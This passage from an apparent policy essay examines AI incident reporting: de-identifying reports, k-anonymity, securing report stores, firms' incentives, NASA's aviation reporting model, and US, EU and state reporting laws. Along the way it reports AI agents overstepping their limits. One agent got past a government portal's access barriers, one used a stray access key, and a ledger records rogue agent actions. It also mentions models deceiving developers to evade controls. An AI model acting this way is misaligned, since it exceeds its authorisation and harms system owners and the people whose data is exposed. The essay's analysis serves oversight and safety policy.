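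The same uncertainty delayed a report about ChatGPT. In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use. The first reviewer closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it, found a fault that occurred only in narrow conditions, fixed it and paid $2,000. OpenAI did not confirm that the information was real, although parts of Uzonyi's write-up treat it as confirmed. In 2025, another researcher made the opposite mistake, publicly warning that an OpenAI transcription model was leaking other people's chats, then apologising when OpenAI explained that the model had received an empty input and made up the text.

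Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to the developer's logs check any report that an answer contained another person's data before anyone closes it. Checking the logs would be slower than repeating the request, but repeating it can't show whether the earlier answer was true. The logs can also reveal the cause, which determines the repair. In June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave a private individual's phone number to a user who had asked for a train company's. The model might have memorised the number, found it online or invented digits that happened to belong to someone. The public record of the case, the OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025), doesn't establish which. It also prints the full name of a man involved, though nobody needs his name to learn from the incident.

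### Why the best evidence is sensitive

A developer investigating a failure wants the prompts, the model's answers and the record of what an agent did. SAFE's draft would have members preserve the agent's credentials too. The files exposed at 302.ai show what such records can contain. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the chat logs, some of them from a sex doll manufacturer's customer service chatbot, included names, birth dates and postal addresses. The wider collection included confidential business documents.

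ChatGPT also keeps short notes about its users, called memories, to tailor later answers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of the memories it studied, and psychological information in 52%. A log of a single conversation could therefore include facts that the user mentioned months earlier.

A real password or access key found in a log needs to be replaced as well as removed from the report, on the assumption that others have seen it. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore of the security company Dragos sent almost two million requests containing fake but traceable secrets to AI services. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* (2026) reports that strangers obtained some of the credentials from at least three providers and tried to use them, in several cases within hours.

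Moore's experiment is also relevant to removing personal details from reports. A language model can rewrite a log quickly, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) includes instructions for one to replace identifying details with invented ones while keeping the medical context. But sending the original log to an outside AI service gives that service a copy, and possibly several intermediaries too. An exchange should run the model on its own computers and have a person check the result.

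### One report for three audiences

The analyst's report on the hiring assistant avoids one privacy problem by using 200 invented CVs instead of real ones. It still needs different versions for the vendor, the members of an exchange and the public.

| Detail | Vendor | Exchange members | Public, after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst and employer | Kept, so that the vendor can ask questions | Removed; the exchange keeps a contact | Removed |
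| Product | Hiring assistant, release 4.2 | Kept | Kept, with the corrected release |
| Job and country | Warehouse manager, United Kingdom | Logistics job, Europe | Removed |
| Time | 2–3 November 2026 | November 2026 | Late 2026 |
| Added sentence | Exact words, encrypted | Its general type; exact words only for members who must test for it | Its general type |
| Test result | 12 of 200, against 1 of 200 unchanged | Kept | Kept |
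| Session numbers | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| Passwords or keys in the logs | Removed and replaced | Removed | Removed |

Anyone with access to the vendor's logs could use session numbers to find the employer, even though the numbers look meaningless. The vendor could probably identify the employer without them, because few customers submit 400 nearly identical CVs in two days. An analyst who wants to stay anonymous even to the vendor would have to give fewer details about the test or ask a coordinator to repeat it from another account.

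Every version keeps the release number and the failure rate because a reader can't do much without them. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) uses a similar method for interviews. A language model identifies the main topic, decides which details to preserve and which to generalise, and lists phrases that someone could search for online to find the speaker. In an incident report, the main topic is the failure, so the warehouse can become a logistics firm while the failure rate of 12 in 200 stays exact.

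### Why removing names is not enough

A report can identify the organisations involved in an incident without naming them, and the more unusual the incident, the easier they are to recognise. For example, if a report described an experimental AI agent that entered a national health insurer's statistics portal in June 2026 while looking up spending on skin medicines, anyone who had followed the news would recognise OpenAI and Services Australia.

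Combinations of ordinary facts can have the same effect. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) cites an estimate from 2000 that postcode, gender and date of birth could single out about 87% of Americans. AI agents that search the web have now made it easy to identify people from ordinary text. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) used a language model with web search to match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. According to Wen and Li, this method identified the speaker in 6 of 24 interviews that mentioned a specific project.

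To measure the danger more exactly, Wen and Li generated 822 interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The five most successful of 15 AI set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers then took a sample of the interviews whose subjects AI could identify and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one set-up still identified the subject in 85.3% of them. Replacing the details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

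These people were unusually easy to find, since all had publicised themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches (3.4%) among the 1,250 real interviews. Companies that report incidents may be more like the Reddit users, because they also publish a lot about their products and customers.

### k-anonymity

The exchange can measure the risk with k-anonymity. It first picks out the fields an outsider could know from elsewhere, such as industry, country and month. A collection of reports is k-anonymous if every report has the same values in those fields as at least k − 1 others. An outsider who knows only those values then has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right report.

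Suppose an exchange holds these six reports about AI hiring tools:

| Business | Country | Month | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse operator | United Kingdom | November | Added sentence raised scores |
| Parcel carrier | United Kingdom | October | Same CV got different scores |
| Haulage firm | Ireland | November | Added sentence raised scores |
| Hospital | France | October | Applicants' addresses leaked |
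| Care home | Belgium | November | Applicants' addresses leaked |
| Dental chain | France | November | Applicants' addresses leaked |

No two reports have the same business, country and month, so k is 1. The exchange could replace those values with broader ones:

| Business | Country | Time | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and storage | United Kingdom or Ireland | Autumn | 3 |
| Health care | France or Belgium | Autumn | 3 |

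Now k is 3, but the list has lost useful information. If the vendor of one of these tools had issued a new release on 1 November, the original list would show that both reports of the added sentence came after it. That would be a reason to examine the new release first, but "autumn" hides the connection. To raise k to 6, the exchange would have to merge everything into "European employers, autumn".

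Even then, k-anonymity wouldn't hide everything. In the version with two groups, all three health care reports describe the same failure. Anyone who knows that a Belgian care home reported to the exchange can conclude that it leaked applicants' addresses, without knowing which report is its own. The exchange could require a mixture of failures in each group, but that would mean broader groups and less detail. K-anonymity also depends on the exchange choosing the right fields, and one odd phrase in the description can identify an organisation however large k is. For an incident as rare as the Medicare breach, there may be no similar reports to group it with.

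### Counts and controlled access

An exchange can avoid describing individual incidents by publishing only totals. It might announce, for example, that three members had lost an access key to an AI agent. That would warn others about the problem, but it wouldn't help a developer fix it, because the steps and settings would be missing.

Totals can also identify members. If the total rises to four just after a company joins, readers will suspect the newcomer. An exchange can reduce this risk by publishing on fixed dates and withholding small numbers. But new kinds of failure start with small numbers, so withholding them would delay the most interesting warnings.

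The exchange could instead keep the full report and limit who can read it. Approved investigators could examine it on the exchange's own system, which would record what they opened and prevent them from downloading it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* applies a simple form of this within one company by restricting access to its vulnerability mailing list. Controlled access preserves the details needed for a repair, but somebody has to vet the readers and monitor them. Small firms like the hiring assistant's vendor may not qualify, and an approved reader can still remember or photograph a page.

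A combination would probably work best for the hiring assistant. The vendor would get the details, members would get the generalised report, and the public would get totals until there was a fix.

### Material that may be illegal to possess

Some evidence is unsafe to share even after de-identification. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a reporter might want to attach the picture as proof. In many places, possessing such an image can be a crime whatever the reason, and the ban may cover synthetic images too. Uploading it would give the form's operator an illegal copy, and automatic forwarding could send copies to a dozen companies.

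The form therefore has to include a question about such material before it lets the reporter attach a file, as FLARE-AI does, and send the reporter to the proper authority instead. Longpre and colleagues found only one existing system that offered such guidance, the AI Incident Database, although Google's vulnerability programme sends researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. The proper authority depends on the country. Britons can report such images to the Internet Watch Foundation, and Americans to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

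The form should tell people not to take screenshots, try to reproduce the result or send the material to a colleague for a second opinion. If the report is refused, the developer might never learn that its safeguards failed. The authority could prevent this by telling the developer the product, release and time, without sending the image. The developer could then search its logs, with legal advice on what it may keep.

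### Protecting the report store

An exchange that collects reports of unfixed flaws holds information that would be especially useful to attackers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which is one reason FLARE-AI keeps no reports by default. In the McHire case, a guessable password and a missing permission check were together enough to open a central database.

Keeping no central copy helps less than it might seem, because the recipients still have theirs. Suppose a reporter sends a flaw to 12 developers, and each has an independent 2% chance of a break-in before the fix:

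chance that at least one copy is stolen = 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

A central store with the same 2% risk would be a thirteenth copy and raise the chance to 23.1%, a small difference for that one report. But a thief who broke into the central store could get the reports of every unfixed flaw at once, rather than only those sent to one developer.

| | Central store | No stored reports |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Can expose the whole collection | Exposes what one recipient holds |
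| Duplicates and patterns | Staff can compare all reports | Each recipient sees only its own |
| Corrections | One update can reach everyone | The reporter has to contact each recipient |
| Lost reports | The store has a copy | A report can disappear if the recipient ignores it and the reporter loses the file |
| Deletion | The store can set one date for its copies | Each recipient decides |

A store with no reports also has nothing for lawyers to demand in a lawsuit. But without records, nobody could have combined the complaints from older job applicants, recognised that five reports described the same flaw, or shown that a vendor had ignored a warning for a year.

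An exchange can keep fewer secrets without losing all of these benefits. It could store an index of each report's product, release, date and type of failure, and encrypt the working details so that only the developers who need them can read them. It could keep reporters' identities in a separate system and delete its copy of the details once the fix is out. The index would still need protection, because an attacker who saw an entry for a serious open flaw in release 4.2 would know where to look. But a thief with only the index would still have to find the flaw, because the exact sentence and the steps to use it would be in the encrypted details.

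## Why organisations report or stay silent

An exchange can protect every report it holds and still receive very few. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders from industry, government and civil society to rank what would most improve AI security. Sharing information and incidents came second for importance. But even when every firm would gain if they all shared, each may be better off keeping quiet.

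### One firm's choice

Suppose eleven firms run similar AI agents, and one finds that its agent used an access key it had come across by chance. Reporting this would cost the firm 0.5 in staff time and 4.5 in expected liability, which is the chance of each lawsuit or fine multiplied by what it would cost. The firm would gain 1 from reporting, perhaps because others send advice. Each of the ten other firms would also gain 1, because it could check its own agents.

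firm's gain = 1 − 0.5 − 4.5 = −4

group's gain = 11 × 1 − 0.5 − 4.5 = 6

The firm stays silent, although the eleven firms together would gain 6 if it reported. If a change in the law cut expected liability to 0.3, the firm would gain 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by reporting, so it would report. The group's gain would rise to 10.2.

The firm will report only if its expected liability falls below 0.5, so halving the liability to 2.25 would not change its decision. A reporting form that took no staff time would not change it either, because the firm would still lose 3.5 by reporting.

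The model leaves out the people an incident harms. If the 4.5 includes compensation for someone whose data the agent exposed, abolishing the liability takes that money from the victim. It is fairer to protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so that a victim can still sue but reporting doesn't make the firm's position worse.

Firms also have a reason to let others do the reporting. If ten other firms each share an incident, a silent firm can learn from all ten reports without contributing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed this problem for security in general in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. They concluded that, without suitable incentives, each firm tries to free ride on the others' security spending and refuses to share, and firms invest too little as a result.

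An exchange can reduce free riding by showing reports only to firms that contribute. In the example, reporting would then bring the firm an extra 10, turning a loss of 4 into a gain of 6 without any change in the law. MITRE's exchange uses a milder version, in which reporting can qualify an organisation for membership. This works least well when an exchange is new, because it needs at least five reports worth 1 each before access to them outweighs the loss of 4. A firm could also send one trivial report to gain access.

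Legal protection doesn't remove the commercial reasons for silence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*, a firm may keep an attack private because it fears for its sales or share price, or because the information would help its competitors. If the ten other firms are competitors, and helping each one costs the reporting firm 0.05 in lost business, the total is 0.5, so even with liability at 0.3 the firm would lose 0.3 by reporting. An exchange therefore has good reason to remove names and to include organisations that don't compete with one another.

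### What companies disclose about their agents

A company can also report an incident but leave out the details that others need. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of cases in which an agent took harmful actions that its operator hadn't intended. By 30 October 2026, the ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026). The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24% of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12% (about 7) with the exact model and version.

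Another company using the same model could not usually tell from these disclosures whether it had the same problem. The missing details are also those a claimant's lawyer would most want, so fear of liability may explain why some were left out. Others may be missing because the company never found the cause.

The ledger was compiled by a single vendor, Manifold, which has a commercial interest in the problem. It includes only incidents that had become public by 30 October, which probably makes the median too short. A September incident could be included only if somebody disclosed it within weeks, and slower disclosures from that month are still to come.

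The 70 days also include any time before the company noticed the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's security team had no written record of the breach for the first 54 of the 97 days before the public announcement. A long delay therefore doesn't prove that a company knew about an incident and hid it.

People in the industry disagree about how fast disclosure should be. Hal Lonas, Trulioo's technology chief, told IT Brew that 70 days "might as well be two years", but he also thought the right delay depends on the type of incident and how long the company needs to fix the weakness. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, would often tell a product's users before the public.

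### How aviation persuades people to report

Pilots have a similar reason to stay silent, because they could lose their licence if they admit a mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. It soon decided that people would report more if somebody else received the reports, and in August it agreed that NASA would do so. The FAA still pays for the system, but NASA runs it and has collected more than 2 million reports since 1976, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

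The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, mechanic, air traffic controller or anyone else describes an event on a form. A separate strip on the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the report concerns a crime or an accident. It sends those reports to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, analysts can use the strip to contact the reporter with questions. They then stamp it with the date and return it without keeping a copy.
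4. The analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the report.
5. NASA promptly passes on urgent hazards, without names, to the FAA and others who can act. Anyone can search the anonymous reports in an online database.

The FAA may not use a report to punish anyone unless it concerns a crime or accident. If the FAA learns of the same violation from another source, such as radar, it can still investigate and record a finding. But it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the person's first in five years. The person must also have reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it, and can use the returned strip as proof.

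Immunity is therefore narrow. It encourages pilots to report quickly, since one who waits to see whether anyone noticed may miss the 10-day deadline. Pilots also have little reason to break rules on purpose and confess afterwards, because deliberate violations don't qualify.

NASA, which keeps the reports, has no stake in them. It can't suspend a pilot, and it bars the programme's analysts and managers from ongoing employment with the FAA or an airline. Many of the analysts are retired controllers, mechanics and pilots, so they understand what they read. In 2021 the FAA said that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

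Two million reports are good evidence that people will use a channel like this, but we can't tell from them how many incidents people still don't report. The effect of the waiver is also hard to separate from that of confidentiality, because reporters get both.

### Where SAFE differs

The August 2026 draft for SAFE is modelled on NASA's system and shares its aim of learning rather than blame, but it lacks some of the features that make reporting safe for pilots.

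| Feature | NASA's system | SAFE's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper of the reports | An agency with no power to punish the reporter | A neutral body outside any vendor's control, still to be set up |
| Immunity | The regulator waives fines and suspensions for inadvertent violations | No safe harbour |
| Identity | Analysts return the name and delete identifying details | The first report is confidential, but the member also tells those affected and may have to publish |
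| Evidence | The reporter's written account | The agent's instructions, steps, permissions and credentials |
| Serious cases | Accidents and crimes go to the authorities, with names | Break-ins and near misses go through the same exchange |

The alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing information to make up for the missing protection, according to Axios. But that habit developed mainly around attacks by outsiders. A company that describes how an outsider attacked it admits much less than a developer that describes how its own agent broke into someone else's system.

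TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a claimant's lawyer could obtain the detailed records that a member preserves for SAFE.

Justin Boitano of NVIDIA told Axios that the harness, the software that runs an agent and can observe everything it does, is like a flight recorder. The comparison is useful for investigations, but it combines accident investigation with voluntary reporting, which are separate parts of aviation safety. Investigators use flight recorders after accidents. NASA's reporting system relies mostly on what people choose to write down, and it excludes accidents, which is part of the reason it can offer confidentiality.

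Copying the FAA's waiver would probably help SAFE less than it helps NASA. Pilots mainly fear losing their licence, which the FAA controls. An AI company must also worry about its customers and the owners of any system its agent entered. If 1.5 of the firm's 4.5 in expected liability came from regulators and 3 from lawsuits, a full waiver by regulators would still leave 3, which is six times the most the firm would accept and still report.

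A law could instead protect the report and any analysis of it, while the original logs stayed available to the courts. The United States did roughly this for hospitals in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Under such a rule, a victim could obtain the same evidence as if the company had never reported. The company would lose nothing by reporting unless the report alerted somebody to a claim they would otherwise have missed. That exception matters for AI agents because the owner of a system may not know that an agent was ever inside it.

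### The American shield for sharing

The United States already protects some sharing through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which covers cyber threat indicators (technical details that help identify an attack or a weakness) and defensive measures. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to promptly dismiss a lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving this information, or for monitoring computer systems, if the company did so in accordance with the Act. The same section creates no duty to share information, warn anyone or act on a warning.

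The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* adds several other rules:

- Companies may exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes without breaking competition law.
- Before sharing, they must remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.
- State and local governments may not use the information to punish lawful activity, and don't have to release it under freedom of information laws.

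The Act doesn't protect a company from claims about the incident itself. If an AI agent exposes a customer's data, the customer can still sue. In the model, the Act would remove only the part of the 4.5 that comes from sharing the information.

The Act also covers only some AI incidents. A description of how an agent got past a portal's access controls would probably qualify as a threat indicator, but a report that a hiring assistant gives older applicants lower scores would not, because it doesn't involve a threat to a computer system. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to update them to include, for example, distillation attacks, in which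 somebody copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

The Act expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The House of Representatives' version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has refused to allow a long renewal unless it bans government pressure over speech on social media.

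Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in sharing among existing participants, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This fits the model, because a company that already shares has paid to set up its procedures, while a newcomer must decide whether to spend that money when the protection might end within weeks. Most AI companies that would join an incident exchange are newcomers.

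Lawyers writing for Mondaq advise companies to check whether the Act covers what they plan to share and, if it doesn't, to rely on contracts. An exchange can require its members by contract to keep reports confidential and not to sue one another over them. But a contract binds only those who sign it, so it can't stop a customer, a regulator or anyone else outside the exchange from using what they learn.

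The Act does not let federal agencies demand information from a company, or withhold threat indicators from companies that don't share their own. An agency relying on the Act therefore could not discourage free riders by rewarding members for contributing, as a private exchange such as MITRE's can.

### Competition law

Competition law limits agreements between rival companies, and fear of prosecution can lead a company's lawyers to advise against sharing, even if the fear is exaggerated. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak raises little difficulty. But if two developers agreed to delay their next models until both had fixed it, a regulator might see either a sensible precaution or an agreement to restrict supply. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of cooperation on safety are lawful.

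The Frontier Model Forum designed its exchange to comply with competition law and protect intellectual property. It limits what members may share and how they may use it, so a company can't use a competitor's warning to plan prices or products.

The exemption in the 2015 Act helps with reports of attacks and weaknesses in computer systems. It probably doesn't cover a warning that a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, though the Forum's members have agreed to discuss that danger too. Official guidance with a few worked examples would make such exchanges easier without a new law.

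### Protection for outside researchers

People outside a company face different risks. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) explains that AI companies' usage policies generally prohibit requests that produce various kinds of undesirable output. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice has to make such a request. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, a legal agreement with the company.

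Stanford CRFM adds that terms may ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that interpreting these phrases broadly can deter people from looking for flaws. The analyst who tested the hiring assistant submitted 400 CVs from invented people in two days. If the vendor's terms required every CV to come from a real applicant, the vendor could close the employer's account instead of investigating the flaw.

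Stanford CRFM proposes a safe harbour, in which a company publishes rules for testing and promises not to take legal action against anyone unless there is evidence that they broke the rules. The rules might require researchers to use their own accounts, avoid other people's data and report a flaw before publishing it. A company can make this promise without waiting for legislation.

The promise binds only the company that makes it. If the analyst's test also overloaded a library provider's server, that provider could still complain. Nor can a company promise that a public prosecutor will do nothing. Researchers who test products built by several firms would need a promise from each firm, or protection in law.

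### What the law requires

Some jurisdictions no longer let companies decide whether to report. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting duties for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. California and New York have since passed laws as well. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content to the government, a much narrower duty than reporting failures in general.

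| Law | Who must report | What | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models; since August 2025 | Developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring; from December 2027 for most | Providers of the systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights rules | Generally 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | Authority in the country where it happened |
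| EU Cyber Resilience Act; since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| California's SB 53; since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained ones | Critical safety incidents, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
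| New York's RAISE Act; from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August that year. New York also amended its Act in 2026, to bring it closer to California's and to set the January 2027 start.

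The laws overlap less than they might appear to in the table. The Cyber Resilience Act treats AI like any other software, so it would cover a library that attackers were using to break into computers if a company supplied the library commercially. It generally does not apply to volunteers who give their code away. The AI Act is the only one of the four that clearly covers unfair treatment. From December 2027, if the hiring assistant discriminated against older applicants in an EU country, its vendor could have to report this even though nobody had attacked the product or been physically hurt.

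None of these laws clearly required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. It happened in Australia, which puts it largely beyond the EU's rules. California's definition mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic harm, and a law with that focus can easily exclude the lesser incidents that come before a catastrophe. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but the public accounts describe an agent getting past a government portal's barriers, not deceiving its developer.

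Governments have also demanded information without waiting for legislation. On 13 October 2026, Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later OpenAI promised to alert Singaporean organisations as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it set no deadline, according to The Straits Times. If OpenAI needed a month of investigation to become confident, it could wait that month before alerting them without breaking its promise.

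Countries may also need to warn one another. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to the Associated Press' *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Such a mechanism would depend on what companies tell their own governments.

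### Coverage against candour

The main argument for mandatory reporting is that voluntary exchanges attract companies that already take safety seriously and miss those with the most to hide. A mandatory rule also applies equally to everyone in the market, so a company that reports honestly doesn't lose business to competitors that stay silent.

Voluntary systems can achieve high coverage too. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States were reported to the FAA's voluntary systems. Several groups report these collisions, including air traffic staff, who supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. But pilots who hit a bird have little reason to be embarrassed and are seldom sued. AI companies would probably report at that rate only if they faced as little risk of embarrassment or lawsuits.

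The main argument against a duty to report is that it can make reports less useful. A company that expects a fine will have lawyers write the report, and they will include little beyond what the law requires.

Laws that make companies report security breaches to an authority are difficult to enforce because a regulator may not be able to tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Laube and Böhme (2016) included this problem in an economic model of such laws and found that, even if reporting greatly reduces losses, it may be hard to set a penalty at which the law benefits society. Penalising every unreported breach punishes companies that didn't know about theirs, but penalising only deliberate concealment gives companies a reason not to look hard for breaches.

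An earlier model in *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) predicts that firms under a reporting duty will spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them. That may be less of a concern for AI agents at present. OpenAI found its June breach only after an unrelated one made it search its records, so more spending on detection would have been welcome. In the same model, a reporting duty makes society better off under some conditions.

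The example of the eleven firms suggests where a duty works best. The firm loses 4 by reporting, so it will stay silent unless the expected penalty for silence is above 4. If *q* is the chance that someone discovers the silence and *F* is the fine:

*q* × *F* > 4, so *F* > 4/*q*

When an AI system causes a death, other people will nearly always find out. If the chance of discovery, *q*, is 80%, any fine above 5 is enough to make the firm report. If an agent tried to get past an access restriction and gave up, hardly anyone outside the company could know. With *q* at 5%, the fine would have to exceed 80, which is out of proportion to an event that harmed nobody. Protecting the firm is a much easier way to get a report in this case, because the firm will report without a fine if its liability is cut to 0.3.

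This is a good argument for combining a legal duty to report serious harm with a protected channel for near misses. Aviation already does both. A report to NASA doesn't replace any legally required report, and accidents don't qualify for confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum also considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses, and warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report.

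The Forum's warning is reasonable if it means that a legal duty should depend on what happened, not on whether the company told anyone. Describing a serious incident in a private exchange should not exempt it from the law, because companies could then use the exchange to avoid their legal duties.

The boundary between near misses and serious incidents will still cause trouble, because a company may not know at first how serious an incident is. Services Australia initially understood that the Medicare breach had involved no credentials, and later learned that it had. If a company had reported a similar case as a near miss through a protected channel, it might hesitate to correct the report for fear of losing protection. A workable rule would protect the first report if the company sent it promptly and in good faith, and would start the legal deadline for reporting to the regulator when the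 company learned of the serious harm. The regulator would get a separate report and could not use the first one as evidence.

Neither channel is well suited to break-ins by agents. They may cause no visible harm, so a duty based on harm may not cover them, and they are unlikely to be discovered because the system's owner may never notice. None of the laws in the table generally requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. A narrow duty to do so within a few days, whether or not anyone was harmed, would have given Services Australia a reason to search its logs in August. The developer could still send its fuller account of what went wrong to a protected exchange.
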